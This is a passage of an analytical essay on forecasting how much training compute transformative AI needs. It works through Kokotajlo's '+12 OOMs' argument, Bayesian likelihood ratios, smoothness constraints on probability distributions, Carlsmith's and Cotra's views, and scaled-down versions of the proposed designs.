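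Kokotajlo pointed out that this is still ruling things out and renormalising, as long as you divide the possibilities finely enough. The two coins can land in four equally likely ways, two of which give a score of 1. Heads on y rules out one of those two, along with the only way of scoring 3. That leaves two equally likely outcomes, one for each remaining score. He was right, and the commenter agreed that every update ends with renormalising. But dividing the possibilities that finely requires knowing how the scores depend on the coins, and someone who knew only the three percentages would have got the wrong answer.

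How you learn that the score isn't 3 also matters. Suppose you don't look at y, and a referee who has seen both coins answers the question "Is the score 3?" with "No". Three of the four outcomes remain and two of them score 1, so 67% is now the correct probability that the score is 1. Renormalising works when all you have is the referee's answer, but the commenter thought that reading Kokotajlo's post was more like looking at one of the coins. As well as the conclusion that 12 OOMs is probably enough, readers see particular reasons for it, and those reasons may have nothing to do with how 4 OOMs could be enough.

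The same commenter also gave an example in terms of compute. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some approach X works, in which case T is at most 5. If X doesn't work, there is only a 0.1% chance that T is that low. The reader also thinks there is a 30% chance that T is 13 or more, which leaves about 50% for 6 to 12. The reader then learns that an unrelated approach, Y, has a 95% chance of working and would need at most 12 OOMs.

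Suppose the probability above 12 falls from 30% to 5%, so 25 percentage points have to move. They should all go to the middle range, raising it from 50% to 75%. The low range should stay at about 20%, because the reader has learned nothing about X. Renormalising would instead raise the low range to about 27% (the commenter's rough figure was 26%).

Kokotajlo objected that ruling out one hypothesis is evidence for its rivals. The commenter replied that it is evidence for at least some of them, but not about every factor that decides between them. How much probability the low range should gain depends on how the reader arrived at 20%. If the 20% was a judgement about X, favourable evidence about Y should not change it. If the reader had no idea how much compute TAI would take and had spread probability over the whole range, the 20% was only a share of the total, and renormalising is a reasonable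 default.

Cotra set some of the weights in her distribution by intuition and based others on a specific account of training. Multiplying all her probabilities by 1.6 is easier to defend for the weights she set by intuition.

### The likelihood ratio

One rule covers the bridge, the coins and the two approaches. Let e be the evidence, here the fact that the five designs look convincing at 12 OOMs to someone who has examined them. A vertical bar means "given that", so P(e | T ≤ 6) is the probability that the designs would look convincing if 6 OOMs or fewer were really enough. Counting T in whole OOMs, Bayes' theorem gives:

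P(T ≤ 6 | e) / P(7 ≤ T ≤ 12 | e) = [P(T ≤ 6) / P(7 ≤ T ≤ 12)] × [P(e | T ≤ 6) / P(e | 7 ≤ T ≤ 12)]

The first fraction on the right is the odds of a low threshold against a middling one before reading about the designs. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the evidence is if the threshold is low with how likely it is if the threshold is middling. Multiplying them gives the new odds.

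In the coin game, the odds of scoring 1 rather than 2 start at 2 to 1. The chance that y is heads is 50% if the score is 1 and 100% if it is 2. Learning that y is heads therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and the odds become 1 to 1. If the referee instead says that the score isn't 3, that would be true with either score, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1.

Renormalising gives the right odds between the low and middle ranges only when the likelihood ratio is 1. If e were the fact that T is at most 12, the ratio would be 1, because that fact is true whether T is 4 or 11. But nobody can observe that T is at most 12. Readers have only an argument for it, and that argument might be more convincing if T is 4 than if T is 11, or the reverse.

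Kokotajlo pictured each hypothesis as having two buckets. The first holds the probability that the hypothesis is true and the argument is convincing, and the second holds the probability that the hypothesis is true and the argument is not convincing. When the argument turns out to be convincing, you empty the second buckets and renormalise the first ones. A hypothesis becomes more probable relative to another if it had a larger share of its probability in its first bucket than the other did.

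### Three readers with the same F(12)

An invented example shows how much the ratio matters. Anna, Ben and Clara all begin with a 15% chance that T is at most 6, a 35% chance that it is from 7 to 12, and a 50% chance that it is above 12. They read about the five designs, find them convincing and raise F(12) from 50% to 80%. But they disagree about how likely the designs were to look convincing under each of these three possibilities.

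Anna's likelihoods for the three ranges are 1, 1 and 0.25. Ben's are 0.538, 1 and 0.215, and Clara's are 1, 0.7 and 0.1975. Each cell of the table is a starting probability multiplied by a likelihood, which gives the contents of Kokotajlo's first bucket. Dividing a cell by the reader's total gives the new probability.

| Reader | T at most 6 | T from 7 to 12 | T above 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
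| Anna | 0.15 × 1 = 0.150, or 24% | 0.35 × 1 = 0.350, or 56% | 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, or 20% | 0.625 |
| Ben | 0.15 × 0.538 = 0.081, or 15% | 0.35 × 1 = 0.350, or 65% | 0.50 × 0.215 = 0.108, or 20% | 0.538 |
| Clara | 0.15 × 1 = 0.150, or 30% | 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245, or 50% | 0.50 × 0.1975 = 0.099, or 20% | 0.494 |

Anna's probability for the low range, for example, becomes 0.150 divided by 0.625, or 0.24. Her likelihood ratio between the low and middle ranges is 1, so her odds stay at 15 to 35, or equivalently 24 to 56. Ben's ratio is 0.538, so his odds fall to 15 to 65. Clara's ratio is 1 divided by 0.7, or about 1.43, so her odds rise to roughly 30 to 50.

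All three think 12 OOMs has an 80% chance of being enough, so they would give the same answer to Kokotajlo's question about the fairy's world. But Clara thinks 6 OOMs is twice as likely to be enough as Ben does, and Ben's view of 6 OOMs hasn't changed.

The effect on their medians is smaller. All three began with a median of 12 OOMs. If Anna and Ben spread their middle probability evenly over the six levels, Anna's median falls to about 8.8 and Ben's to about 9.2. Even if Ben put all of his extra 30 percentage points on 10, 11 and 12, his median would fall to about 10. So a reader who accepts a high F(12) has a good reason to lower the median requirement, and therefore to move Cotra's median date earlier, without settling the dispute about likelihoods. The chance of TAI within the next few years depends much more on that dispute.

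### The beliefs behind the likelihoods

**Anna** treats the post much as Kokotajlo first described it. He said its content was roughly that 12 OOMs is probably enough, and that it implied little about 6 OOMs in either direction. The low range could become less likely relative to the middle only if the post were evidence against low thresholds in particular, and he thought that would be strange when the post didn't discuss them.

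The coin game shows why this isn't quite enough to make the ratio 1. Looking at y gives you no information about x, but a score of 1 still becomes less likely relative to a score of 2. A middling threshold becomes more likely because it depends on existing methods continuing to work as developers scale them up, which is what the designs support. A low threshold doesn't get the same support if it depends on something else.

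Ben thinks low thresholds do depend on something else. The commenter with the coins held a similar view, and summarized the post as "12 OOMs is probably enough (without things needing to scale surprisingly well)". The commenter's own probability for low thresholds came mostly from the possibility that things *would* scale surprisingly well, perhaps because several improvements unexpectedly amplified each other. Kokotajlo's designs mostly do familiar things on an enormous scale, so they provide little evidence about whether such a surprise will happen.

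Ben's odd-looking 0.538 follows from this belief. He gives a 15% chance to a surprise that makes 6 OOMs or fewer enough. Setting surprises aside, his other probabilities are in the ratio 35 to 50, so he thinks ordinary scaling has a 41% chance of producing TAI within 12 OOMs and a 59% chance of needing more. He would expect to find the designs convincing for certain in the first case, and with a probability of 0.215 in the second. Since a surprise tells him nothing about ordinary scaling, the chance of convincing designs in a world with a surprise is just the average:

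0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 0.215 ≈ 0.54

This is also the chance he gave to finding the designs convincing before he read about them, which is why F(6) doesn't move.

Kokotajlo tried to reconstruct this view using two variables, whether researchers would soon have new ideas and whether current methods would scale. With new ideas, fewer than 7 OOMs would be enough. Without them, TAI would take 7 to 12 OOMs if current methods scaled, and more than 12 if they didn't. Someone who became convinced that current methods scale would then rule out the highest range, but also the part of the lowest range in which new ideas arrive and current methods don't scale. Kokotajlo said this made a fair amount of sense to him, although he thought the hypothesis that current methods scale covered many levels, starting at 1, and not only those from 7 to 12.

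New ideas are an awkward choice for the first variable because T concerns only the methods of 2020. The commenter's amendment avoids this problem by proposing instead that current methods could scale in a way that makes the compute requirement grow unusually slowly. For example, a larger system might become more capable and also get better at learning. If both gains were proportional to compute and multiplied each other, ability would grow with the square of compute, and a system that would otherwise need 12 OOMs would need only 6. The commenter called the example silly and invited readers to replace it.

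If scaling is this favourable, thresholds above 12 were already unlikely, so ruling them out adds very little probability to the low range. If scaling is ordinary, ruling them out leaves a lot of probability to redistribute, but most of it goes to the middle range because ordinary scaling makes low thresholds unlikely.

Still, few people would hold Ben's view in its pure form. The commenter guessed, off the top of their head, that about 80% of their probability for a threshold below 4 OOMs came from such surprises and 20% from straightforward scaling. If we split the 15% at 6 OOMs the same way, the 12 percentage points from surprises stay fixed and the 3 from scaling are renormalised. To leave 20% above 12 OOMs, those 3 points and the 35 between 6 and 12 OOMs must grow to a total of 68. The 3 points become 5.4, so F(6) rises to about 17%, which is closer to Ben's figure than to Anna's.

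The designs may also be better evidence about surprises than Ben allows. Kokotajlo's case for OmegaStar and GPT-7 relies on transfer learning and few-shot learning improving as models grow, and a system that gets better at learning as it grows is the commenter's own example of a favourable surprise. Anyone who finds OmegaStar convincing because they expect strong transfer between tasks should therefore also think a low threshold somewhat more likely. Ben's assumption of independence is easier to defend for surprises that the models of 2020 would have shown no sign of.

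**Clara** accepts Kokotajlo's later claim that his arguments would have worked almost as well with 10 OOMs as with 12. If so, the designs are evidence against a threshold of 11 or 12 OOMs as well as 13 or more, so part of the middle range also becomes less likely.

Her figure of 0.7 could come from a gradual decline. She might be certain to find the designs convincing if T were 7, 8 or 9, but have a probability of 0.6 of finding them convincing if T were 10, 0.4 if it were 11 and 0.2 if it were 12. These six probabilities average 0.7, and the 0.2 at 12 is almost the same as her 0.1975 for everything above 12. If she starts with her probability spread evenly across the middle range, her median falls to about 7.7. Anna, by contrast, thinks the designs are four times as likely to look convincing if T is 12 as if it is 13, even though they would fall only slightly short at 13.

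This makes Clara's likelihoods more natural than Anna's near the top of the range, provided that the designs still work with less compute. The commenter agreed that someone convinced by a similar argument that 9 OOMs would almost certainly be enough should greatly reduce the probability between 9 and 12. But the lowest levels don't necessarily gain the most. The commenter expected that, for some people, the range from 5 to 8 would gain proportionally more than the range from 1 to 4. An argument that works at 9 or 10 OOMs lends some support to 8, because a similar design might work there, but it may have no bearing on 2.

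My single range up to 6 OOMs hides that difference, because Clara's likelihood might be 1 at 5 OOMs but closer to Ben's 0.538 at 2 OOMs.

### Where the exchange ended

The two sides came to agree on the form of the calculation. Kokotajlo conceded that readers aren't completely ignorant of how the evidence bears on the lower levels, so they can't assume it affects them all equally, and said the same is true of almost any argument. Both sides also agreed that the likelihoods matter and vary with the level of T, and that if the argument for 12 OOMs works nearly as well at 10, the upper part of the middle range should lose probability too.

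The commenter thought that most people who accepted the case for 12 OOMs should become at least slightly more confident in the range from 1 to 6, though by less than full renormalising would imply. Their own probability for a threshold below 4 had risen, but only very slightly. This position differs considerably from the reviewer's original claim that a 10^12-dollar plan is no reason to update on whether 10^6 dollars would be enough.

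Collman, one of the three reviewers, later applied a similar distinction to Cotra's whole method. In *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, he argues that even if the method is sound, it "measures an upper bound, not a median". If he is right, Cotra's median of about 12 OOMs is too high, as Kokotajlo thought, but the upper bound alone doesn't determine how much lower the median should be.

Kokotajlo and the commenter still disagreed about the shape of the likelihoods. Kokotajlo expected them to be lowest above 12 OOMs, higher from 7 to 12 and highest below that, so that the low range would gain even more than renormalising gives it. The commenter expected the largest gains somewhere in the middle and thought a threshold of 1 OOM would be almost independent of the designs. Kokotajlo also argued separately that probability should be spread smoothly over the levels. He acknowledged that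 his choice to write about 12 OOMs instead of 6 might look suspicious. He felt they were partly arguing in circles, though still making progress, and suggested a call.

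## The argument that the probability should be spread smoothly

Ben, the invented reader who raised F(12) to 80% and kept F(6) at 15%, has 65% of his probability between 7 and 12 OOMs. Kokotajlo thought that putting more than 60% in that range was overconfident. People know too little about what TAI requires, he argued, to be so sure that the threshold lies in one particular stretch of six OOMs, so the probability should rise and fall gradually. He made this argument in his replies to the reviewers, and it has three steps:

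1. There is an 80% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough.
2. Nobody has a good reason to think a threshold of 11 OOMs much likelier than a threshold of 13.
3. The probability therefore can't pile up just below 12 OOMs and then collapse, so a substantial share of the 80% must lie at 6 OOMs or below.

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* already made this argument in a footnote. Kokotajlo multiplies Cotra's probabilities below 12 OOMs by 1.6, which means multiplying those above by 0.4. If Cotra thought 12 and 13 OOMs equally likely, the new distribution makes 12 four times as likely as 13. Kokotajlo called such a sudden drop silly. He thought the curve should already be fairly low by 12 OOMs, which would move probability to smaller amounts of compute and make his date of about 2040 somewhat earlier.

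His rule of thumb was that someone who puts 80% probability on 12 OOMs being enough should put at least 50% on 9 and at least 25% or so on 6. He said he could have written similar posts about 9 OOMs and 6 OOMs, each only somewhat less plausible than the one before. He himself went further than the rule and thought the first six OOMs deserved about as much probability as the next six.

### Kokotajlo's graph

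Kokotajlo drew a distribution for someone who accepts an 80% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough but really doesn't want to believe that TAI is near. It assigns 1% to a threshold of 1 OOM, 2% to 2 OOMs, and so on up to 12% at 12 OOMs. The first six add up to 21% and the next six to 57%, totaling 78%. The remaining 22% covers everything higher, including the 2% he reserved for the possibility that not even repeating evolution would work.

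On the way up, each OOM gets one percentage point more probability than the one before. Declining at the same rate would take another 66 points (11 + 10 + 9 and so on), but only 22 remain. The curve therefore climbs for twelve OOMs and then has to fall to almost nothing within about five. Kokotajlo asked how anyone could be confident in such a steep drop, since it requires distinguishing between two outlandish and very similar scenarios.

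This is clearer further from the peak than in his comparison of 11 OOMs with 13. The remaining 22 points could be split 9.5, 7, 4.5 and 1 across 13 to 16 OOMs. Then 11 OOMs would get 11% and 13 OOMs would get 9.5%, which is a small and reasonable difference, but 8 OOMs would get 8% and 16 OOMs would get 1%.

Kokotajlo meant the graph to be as charitable as possible to people who disagreed with him, and it still shows about a 20% probability that 6 OOMs would be enough. He concluded that anyone who accepted 80% at 12 OOMs but wanted less than 20% at 6 would need a curve at least as steep as the one in the graph, and would be overconfident.

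### How much smoothness it takes

Whether that follows depends on what counts as smooth. We can define smoothness precisely by setting a maximum ratio, r, between the probabilities of neighbouring OOMs. If r is 1.5, no OOM may be more than 1.5 times as likely as the one just above or below it, including OOMs beyond 12. We can then fix F(12) at 80% and find the smallest F(6) that the rule allows.

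The calculation starts above 12 OOMs. If a threshold of 12 has probability p, then 13 must have at least p/r, 14 at least p/r², and so on. These add up to p/(r − 1), which has to fit into the remaining 20%:

p ≤ 0.20 × (r − 1)

With r = 1.5, a threshold of 12 OOMs can have a probability of at most 10%, so 11 can have at most 15%. To keep F(6) as small as possible, the curve should start very low, grow by a factor of 1.5 at every step, and fall only where these limits require it. The probabilities from 1 to 6 OOMs are then 0.5%, 0.7%, 1.1%, 1.6%, 2.5% and 3.7%, or about 10% in total. Those from 7 to 12 are 5.5%, 8.3%, 12.4%, 18.7%, 15% and 10%, which make up the other 70%.

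The same method gives the other rows of the table. The last column reserves 10% for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough, as Cotra did for thresholds beyond all her anchors. This leaves only 10% for finite thresholds above 12 OOMs.

| Largest ratio between neighbours | Most probability possible at 12 OOMs | Smallest F(6) | Smallest F(6) if 10% goes to "no amount is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
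| 1.25 | 5% | 29% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 3% |

The minimum falls quickly because the ratios compound. Over six steps, a ratio of 1.25 grows to about 4, 1.5 to about 11, and 2 to 64. Someone could give each OOM nearly the same probability as the next and still be confident that the threshold is closer to 11 than to 5. Premise 2 of Kokotajlo's argument compares levels two OOMs apart, but the argument's conclusion is about levels much further away.

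We can also work out how large a difference in probability between neighbouring orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute each estimate requires. Kokotajlo's 25% is the minimum if neighbouring OOMs differ in probability by no more than about 28%. To go below 20%, a reader has to think some OOM is at least a third more likely than its neighbour. Ben can keep his 15% if he allows differences of 40%. Kokotajlo may find that overconfident, but it doesn't seem absurd to me to judge one amount of compute 40% more likely than another that is ten times larger or smaller, and his argument gives no reason to set the limit at 28%.

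The last column supports his argument, though. Any probability that a reader assigns to "no amount is enough" can't be used to make the slope above 12 OOMs gentler. With r = 1.25, reserving 10% for that possibility requires more than half of the total probability to be at or below 6 OOMs. A reader who accepts 80% at 12 OOMs and thinks that most of the remaining 20% represents an insurmountable obstacle therefore has to choose between a high F(6) and a steep drop in probability.

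A stricter assumption is that the probability per OOM never rises. Each of the first six levels is then at least as likely as any of the next six, so the first six hold at least half of the 80%, and F(6) is at least 40%. But this assumption makes 10^24 FLOP at least as likely a threshold as any higher level, even though Cotra gave a probability of about zero to 10^23 FLOP, which is only one OOM lower and which developers had already used. The assumption avoids an abrupt change in probability at 12 OOMs but creates one at the first OOM. Kokotajlo's graph, which starts at 1% and climbs, is more consistent with his own principle.

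### Carlsmith's reply

Kokotajlo also put the argument to Carlsmith in 2021, in one of the outside reviews that Open Philanthropy had requested of Carlsmith's draft report on the dangers of AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith (2021) collected the reviews, with some of his responses, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith's estimates concern what he called APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems, so they answer a slightly different question from F(12) and F(6).

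Carlsmith read Kokotajlo as saying that anyone who gives 80% probability to 12 OOMs being enough should give at least 40% to 6, and he rejected this. He thought it would require giving every OOM from 1 to 12 the same probability, which is a much stronger requirement than avoiding a spike around 12. After seeing the graphs, he said he had read the claim too quickly as a general rule that the probability at 6 OOMs should be at least half the probability at 12. He accepted something close to Kokotajlo's point for a person who starts from 80%, though his own figure at 12 OOMs was lower.

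He had built that figure in stages:

- He gave a 35% chance that scaling up and fine-tuning systems like GPT-7 would be enough.
- If that failed, he gave a 40% chance to training in the style of OmegaStar, along with longer tasks and some evolution-like selection. Forty per cent of the remaining 65% is 26%.
- If both failed, he gave a 10% chance to everything else, which added about 4%.

The total is 65%. Carlsmith made each estimate conditional on the earlier routes having failed, to allow for flaws the designs might share. If scaling up language models didn't work, he would become more pessimistic about the methods of 2020 in general. He said he was making the numbers up as he went along and expected them to change.

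Kokotajlo then gave 25% to 10^29 FLOP or less, which is F(6). This leaves 40% for the range from 7 to 12 OOMs, so the average OOM gets about 4% in the lower range and 7% in the upper one. He drew a curve to match, with 10% on even 50 OOMs not being enough, and found that it looked smooth and differed only a little from Cotra's. These numbers do allow a smooth curve, since the 25% that remains for finite thresholds above 12 OOMs could start at 5% for 13 OOMs and fall by a fifth with each further OOM.

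Someone who puts about 55% by 12 OOMs can hold a low F(6) without any of the steepness that Kokotajlo objected to. For example, if the probabilities rise in equal steps to a peak at 12 OOMs and then fall in equal steps, in the proportions 1, 2, 3 up to 12 and back down to 1, the total is 54% by 12 OOMs and only 15% by 6. Kokotajlo agreed that at 55% a reader is free to put relatively little by 6 OOMs. At 65% the smoothness rule still limits how low F(6) can go, but the minimum falls to 15% with a ratio of 1.25, 6% with 1.5 and 1% with 2.

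The argument is therefore strongest for readers who already agree with Kokotajlo about the five designs. Anyone unconvinced by OmegaStar and Amp can reject premise 1, and then the smoothness argument gives them little reason to change their mind about 6 OOMs. Carlsmith had only 65% at 12 OOMs but still gave 6 OOMs 25%, the figure that Kokotajlo's rule of thumb implies for someone with 80% at 12 OOMs.

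Carlsmith subtracted another five points, which put him at roughly 20%, when he turned F(6) into a forecast for 2030. Even if 10^29 FLOP were enough in principle, developers would still have to collect data, raise money and run experiments in sequence, and he didn't assume anyone would spend $50 billion on one training run by then. Kokotajlo, who was at 50%, said the difference hardly mattered for practical decisions. Carlsmith thought it could matter a good deal, especially if AI is more dangerous when it arrives early.

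Kokotajlo later tried to show how early a date Carlsmith's numbers implied. He guessed that 65% at 12 OOMs and 25% at 6 put the median near 10, entered that requirement into an online model of AI progress, and got a 50% chance of a "singularity" by 2033. His guess about the median is sound, since a straight line between the two figures crosses 50% at 9.75 OOMs. The date is less certain because it depends on the model's other settings, and because Kokotajlo didn't say how he had allowed for the delays that led Carlsmith to make his deduction.

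### Why count in orders of magnitude

Whether a distribution is smooth also depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP or in orders of magnitude. If someone spread their probability evenly from 0 to 10^35 FLOP, the distribution would be flat, but 90% of it would lie above 10^34 and only one part in a million below 10^29, so F(6) would be practically zero. Kokotajlo's argument works only if each tenfold increase in compute should get a similar probability, rather than each equal addition of FLOP.

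There are good reasons to measure compute in multiples. Cotra's estimate for a neural network is a product of uncertain quantities, such as the computation the model performs each second and the length of the horizon. A tenfold error in any of them shifts the estimate by one order of magnitude (OOM), whether it was 10^29 or 10^35, so such errors spread the probability over OOMs. Compute budgets also grow by multiplication, and researchers had found that language models improved fairly steadily each time compute was multiplied by a given factor.

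More recent forecasting uses the same scale. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers the first year after AI systems take over all the research at an AI company. Its median guess is that progress in that year would equal something like 6 OOMs of effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. That forecast leaves open the question in the title, which is how much more capable those OOMs would make AI systems. OOMs of effective compute measure inputs, and equal steps on this scale need not bring developers equally far towards TAI. If some necessary ability appeared only once models passed a certain size, the distribution could have a real peak even on this scale.

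### Reasons for a peak

One reviewer defended a steep drop in probability after 12 OOMs, and argued that the designs make 12 OOMs seem almost certain to be enough. If 12 turned out not to be enough, something about reaching TAI with existing methods must be fundamentally difficult, and a thirteenth OOM would probably not help. The reviewer admitted that it felt odd to reason about 13 OOMs from what had happened at 12.

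This is a good reason to expect a drop somewhere, but not at 12 in particular. In Kokotajlo's graph, 34 points of probability lie above 11 OOMs, and 12 of them are at 12, so someone who learned that 11 OOMs were not enough would give the next one a 35% chance of making the difference. The reviewer's argument requires that chance to fall from 35% after a failure at 11 to nearly zero after a failure at 12. Nothing in the designs explains the fall. 12 OOMs was roughly Cotra's median, and Kokotajlo also preferred it to 6 because he was wary of publishing designs for powerful AI that needed less compute. Neither fact suggests that anything special happens at 12. If a fundamental difficulty is the likeliest explanation for a failure at 12, it is probably also the likeliest explanation at 10 or 11. The curve should then turn down earlier, which moves some probability to lower levels, though perhaps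 only as far as 8 or 9.

A specific account of how training works would be a better reason for a peak. Cotra's genome and medium-horizon anchors have medians of 10.5 and 11.5 OOMs, and she gives them a combined weight of 40%. A reader who trusted one of those accounts could reasonably concentrate probability near 11 OOMs. The width of the peak should depend on how precisely they know the quantities in the calculation, and Cotra's own ranges were many OOMs wide.

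Cotra also told Kokotajlo that she would respond to evidence against high thresholds by giving less weight to the hypotheses that predict them, such as the evolution anchor, because she saw no particular reason to cut just a few OOMs off the top. Since each hypothesis covers a wide range, this lowers the upper part of the curve gradually. Her approach supports Kokotajlo's objection to a cliff without requiring a fixed share of the probability to lie at 6 OOMs.

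Cotra's method can also produce a peak at a lower level. For someone who expected a scaled-up GPT to be transformative, she suggested relying heavily on the short-horizon anchor and perhaps narrowing its range of horizons from 1–1,000 seconds to something like 0.1–30. The range's geometric mean would then fall from about 32 seconds to just under 2. Compute is proportional to the horizon, so the median requirement would fall from 8 OOMs to a little under 7. Carlsmith said much of his own probability came from GPT-7 and OmegaStar, as examples of short horizons and the lower end of longer ones. A reader who finds those examples persuasive has grounds for a fairly high F(6) that don't depend on smoothness. If a reader instead expects training to need medium horizons, that expectation supports a peak near 12 and gives them an answer to Kokotajlo's charge of overconfidence.

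### Whether the method would have failed before

Carlsmith worried that Kokotajlo's case was persuasive partly because a trillion sounds impressive. He proposed applying the method to earlier periods, without hindsight, to see what probability of TAI it would have given to each millionfold increase in the compute of the largest AI experiment. The test is demanding because errors accumulate. A forecaster who gave 25% to each of three successive millionfold increases would have put a 58% probability on TAI arriving by the end of the third.

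Kokotajlo replied that a trillion had no such effect on him, and that he had described the designs because a trillion was just a number. He also thought the method would have done fine in the past. A forecaster in 2010 had no scaling trends to extrapolate and had never seen few-shot learning. He thought leading AI experts that year, if shown a description of Amp, would have doubted that it could even write grammatical English, and might have wondered why its size mattered. They would have had no reason to put 80% on 12 OOMs being enough. He thought a very astute observer might have begun to get early dates from the method by 2015.

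An example shows why the 80% has to rest on evidence of that kind. Suppose a forecaster in 2012 gave 80% to the 12 OOMs above that year's largest run and, following the rule of thumb, 25% to the first six. By 2020, according to Lohn and Musser's figures, developers had used nearly six of those OOMs without producing TAI. That wouldn't have surprised the forecaster, who had given it a 75% probability. But after ruling out the first six, the forecaster would have 55 of the remaining 75 points on the next six, or 73%. Carlsmith gave roughly the same six OOMs 25% in his 2021 exchange with Kokotajlo. It is inconsistent to start afresh every few years with 80% on the next 12 OOMs, because the range covers higher amounts of compute each time.

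Kokotajlo gave a further reason why earlier forecasters would not have gone wrong. Before 2010, he said, training compute grew only as fast as hardware improved, so they would have expected one or two OOMs of growth per decade instead of five or six. This would have kept their dates late, but they would have badly underestimated growth in the 2010s. A forecaster who also overestimated F(6) might have published a sensible date because the two errors offset each other.

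His other reason was that artificial networks would reach the size range of the human brain, about 10^14 to 10^16 connections, in the 2020s. Carlsmith had already listed brain-related milestones among the ways the period was different, along with the recent successes of large models and the measured returns to scaling. Unlike the scaling trends, a comparison with the brain doesn't depend on results that only later forecasters could have seen. It also gives a reason to favour particular levels of compute, which the argument from smoothness can't.

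## What happens when the designs are made a million times cheaper

The smoothness argument is about the shape of a curve and doesn't depend on what Kokotajlo's five designs are. A more direct way to think about 6 OOMs is to cut the designs' compute from 10^35 FLOP to 10^29 and see what is left of them.

Testing each design at 10^29 FLOP means finding the step that uses most of the compute, asking whether the result depends on it, and working out how much of that step could still be run. If a design needs all its compute, the same calculation that makes it look feasible at 12 OOMs is evidence against its feasibility at 6. If most of the compute goes to something optional, the design is also evidence that less compute could be enough.

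### The choice of 12

Some readers will doubt that 6 OOMs would be enough before they have looked at any design. Kokotajlo would have made a stronger case for early TAI by arguing that 6 was enough, so his choice to write about 12 suggests that he couldn't.

He also chose it because it matched Cotra's median and put "an extra smidgen of distance" between his post and ideas for building powerful AI soon. He said he could have made much the same point with 6 OOMs, but not with 3, because those numbers would have been too small.

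Knowing these reasons weakens the inference. Suppose Anna, the invented reader who ended up with F(6) at 24%, thinks Kokotajlo had a 90% chance of writing about 12 OOMs if 6 were not enough, but only a 50% chance if they were. By Bayes' theorem, seeing that he chose 12 should lower her 24% to 15%. If she then learns his reasons and concludes that he had a 90% chance of choosing 12 either way, she should return to 24%.

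Some doubt should remain, because Kokotajlo claimed only that he could have argued for 6 OOMs. He didn't publish the designs that would use less compute, so readers have to work them out themselves.

### What 10^29 FLOP would buy

The table gives one way of shrinking each design. The Amp figures use the commenter's corrected figure of two FLOP per parameter for running the model. They also assume 1,000 tokens per call, since the commenter considered one token unrealistically low. The Crystal Nights figures use Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain and leave out the compute needed for the virtual world.

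| Design | What uses the compute | What is left at 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A brain-sized network practising 30,000 games | The same games with a network 33 times AlphaStar's size |
| Amp | Training GPT-7, then evolving bureaucracies | A model with 10^14 parameters and 10^14 data points, then 1,400 generations of 1,400 bureaucracies making 100,000 calls each |
| Crystal Nights | Running the brains of evolving creatures | 100,000 human-sized brains for 30 years each |
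| Skunkworks | A million designs, each with a million times more compute per simulation | 1,000 designs, each with 1,000 times more compute per simulation |
| Neuromorph | Ten billion simulated brains, each for a year | 10,000 simulated brains, each for a year |

The compute needed to train OmegaStar is the product of the network's size, the number of games and the amount of practice on each game. With all 30,000 games kept, the network would have about three times as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. The network could be 1,000 times AlphaStar's size if only 1,000 games were kept.

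The practice is probably the easiest part to cut. The main reason to expect much from OmegaStar is transfer learning, which should also let it learn its 20,000th game with far less practice than its first. If it needed, on average, a thousandth as much practice per game as AlphaStar had on StarCraft, 10^29 FLOP would be enough to train a network 33,000 times AlphaStar's size on all 30,000 games.

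Kokotajlo wanted people to debate whether a 6-OOM OmegaStar was significantly less likely to work than the original, or whether the reasons for and against it were basically the same. Some of the reasons are the same. For example, both versions fail if thousands of short games can't teach a system to plan over years. But anyone who is confident in OmegaStar because it is as large as a human brain has much less reason to think the smaller version would work.

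Amp loses more of its original support. The smaller, 10^29 model has about 570 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and 330 times as much data, an increase of less than three OOMs in each. According to Kokotajlo, the trends of the time predicted near-optimal performance on GPT-3's original tasks after four OOMs of each, or eight OOMs of compute. That prediction supports GPT-7 but not the smaller model. The smaller model might still be transformative, since nobody knows whether TAI needs near-optimal performance on those tasks, but that claim would need a separate argument.

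Shrinking a design may also be the wrong way to use a smaller budget. A former neuroscientist who commented on Kokotajlo's post would instead have switched to a different type of brain model, using Blue Brain, a very detailed simulation project, with 12 OOMs; Nengo, a simpler simulator, with 9; and the company Numenta's still more abstract model of the cortex with 4. A sceptic replied that, from a brief look, they couldn't see what Nengo or Numenta could do that ordinary neural networks couldn't. The general point is still sound, because T depends on the best use of each budget, and a scaled-down copy of a design meant for far more compute is unlikely to be the best use of 10^29 FLOP.

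### Crystal Nights with a trillionfold saving

Cotra estimated the computation done by evolution at 10^41 FLOP. Crystal Nights therefore needs a search a million times more efficient than evolution to run on 10^35 FLOP, and a trillion times more efficient to run on 10^29. If starting with large-brained land animals saves one or two orders of magnitude, Kokotajlo's other suggestions would have to save ten or eleven at the smaller budget, instead of four or five.

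Kokotajlo accepted that his calculation was probably evidence against a 6-OOM version, though he doubted that many readers had expected one to work.

With a millionth of the compute, the breeders in the chimpanzee comparison could raise only a million animals instead of a trillion, perhaps as 1,000 generations of 1,000 animals each. That doesn't sound hopeless, but the developers would first have to use some of the same 10^29 FLOP to make something as smart as a chimpanzee.

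The result may not need simulated evolution. Crystal Nights uses evolution to find an ingredient that neural networks lack, and researchers could look for it themselves. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, guessed that they would need 10 to 100 training runs to find settings that produced something as smart as a person. If each run used 10^28 FLOP, the figure from Cotra's lifetime anchor, the total would be 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP. But Crystal Nights was meant for people who doubt that researchers would find the missing ingredient, and they have no reason to accept Byrnes's guess.

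### What one failure rules out

T is the smallest of all the routes' thresholds, so learning for certain that Crystal Nights fails at 10^29 FLOP would have little effect on F(6) unless the reader had been relying on that route.

For example, suppose a reader thinks 6 OOMs has a 25% chance of being enough and Crystal Nights has a 2% chance of working at that level. Ruling out Crystal Nights at 6 OOMs removes those 2 percentage points and leaves 23 out of 98, so F(6) falls to about 23.5%. If the reader learned that Crystal Nights worked at 6 OOMs, F(6) would rise to 100%.

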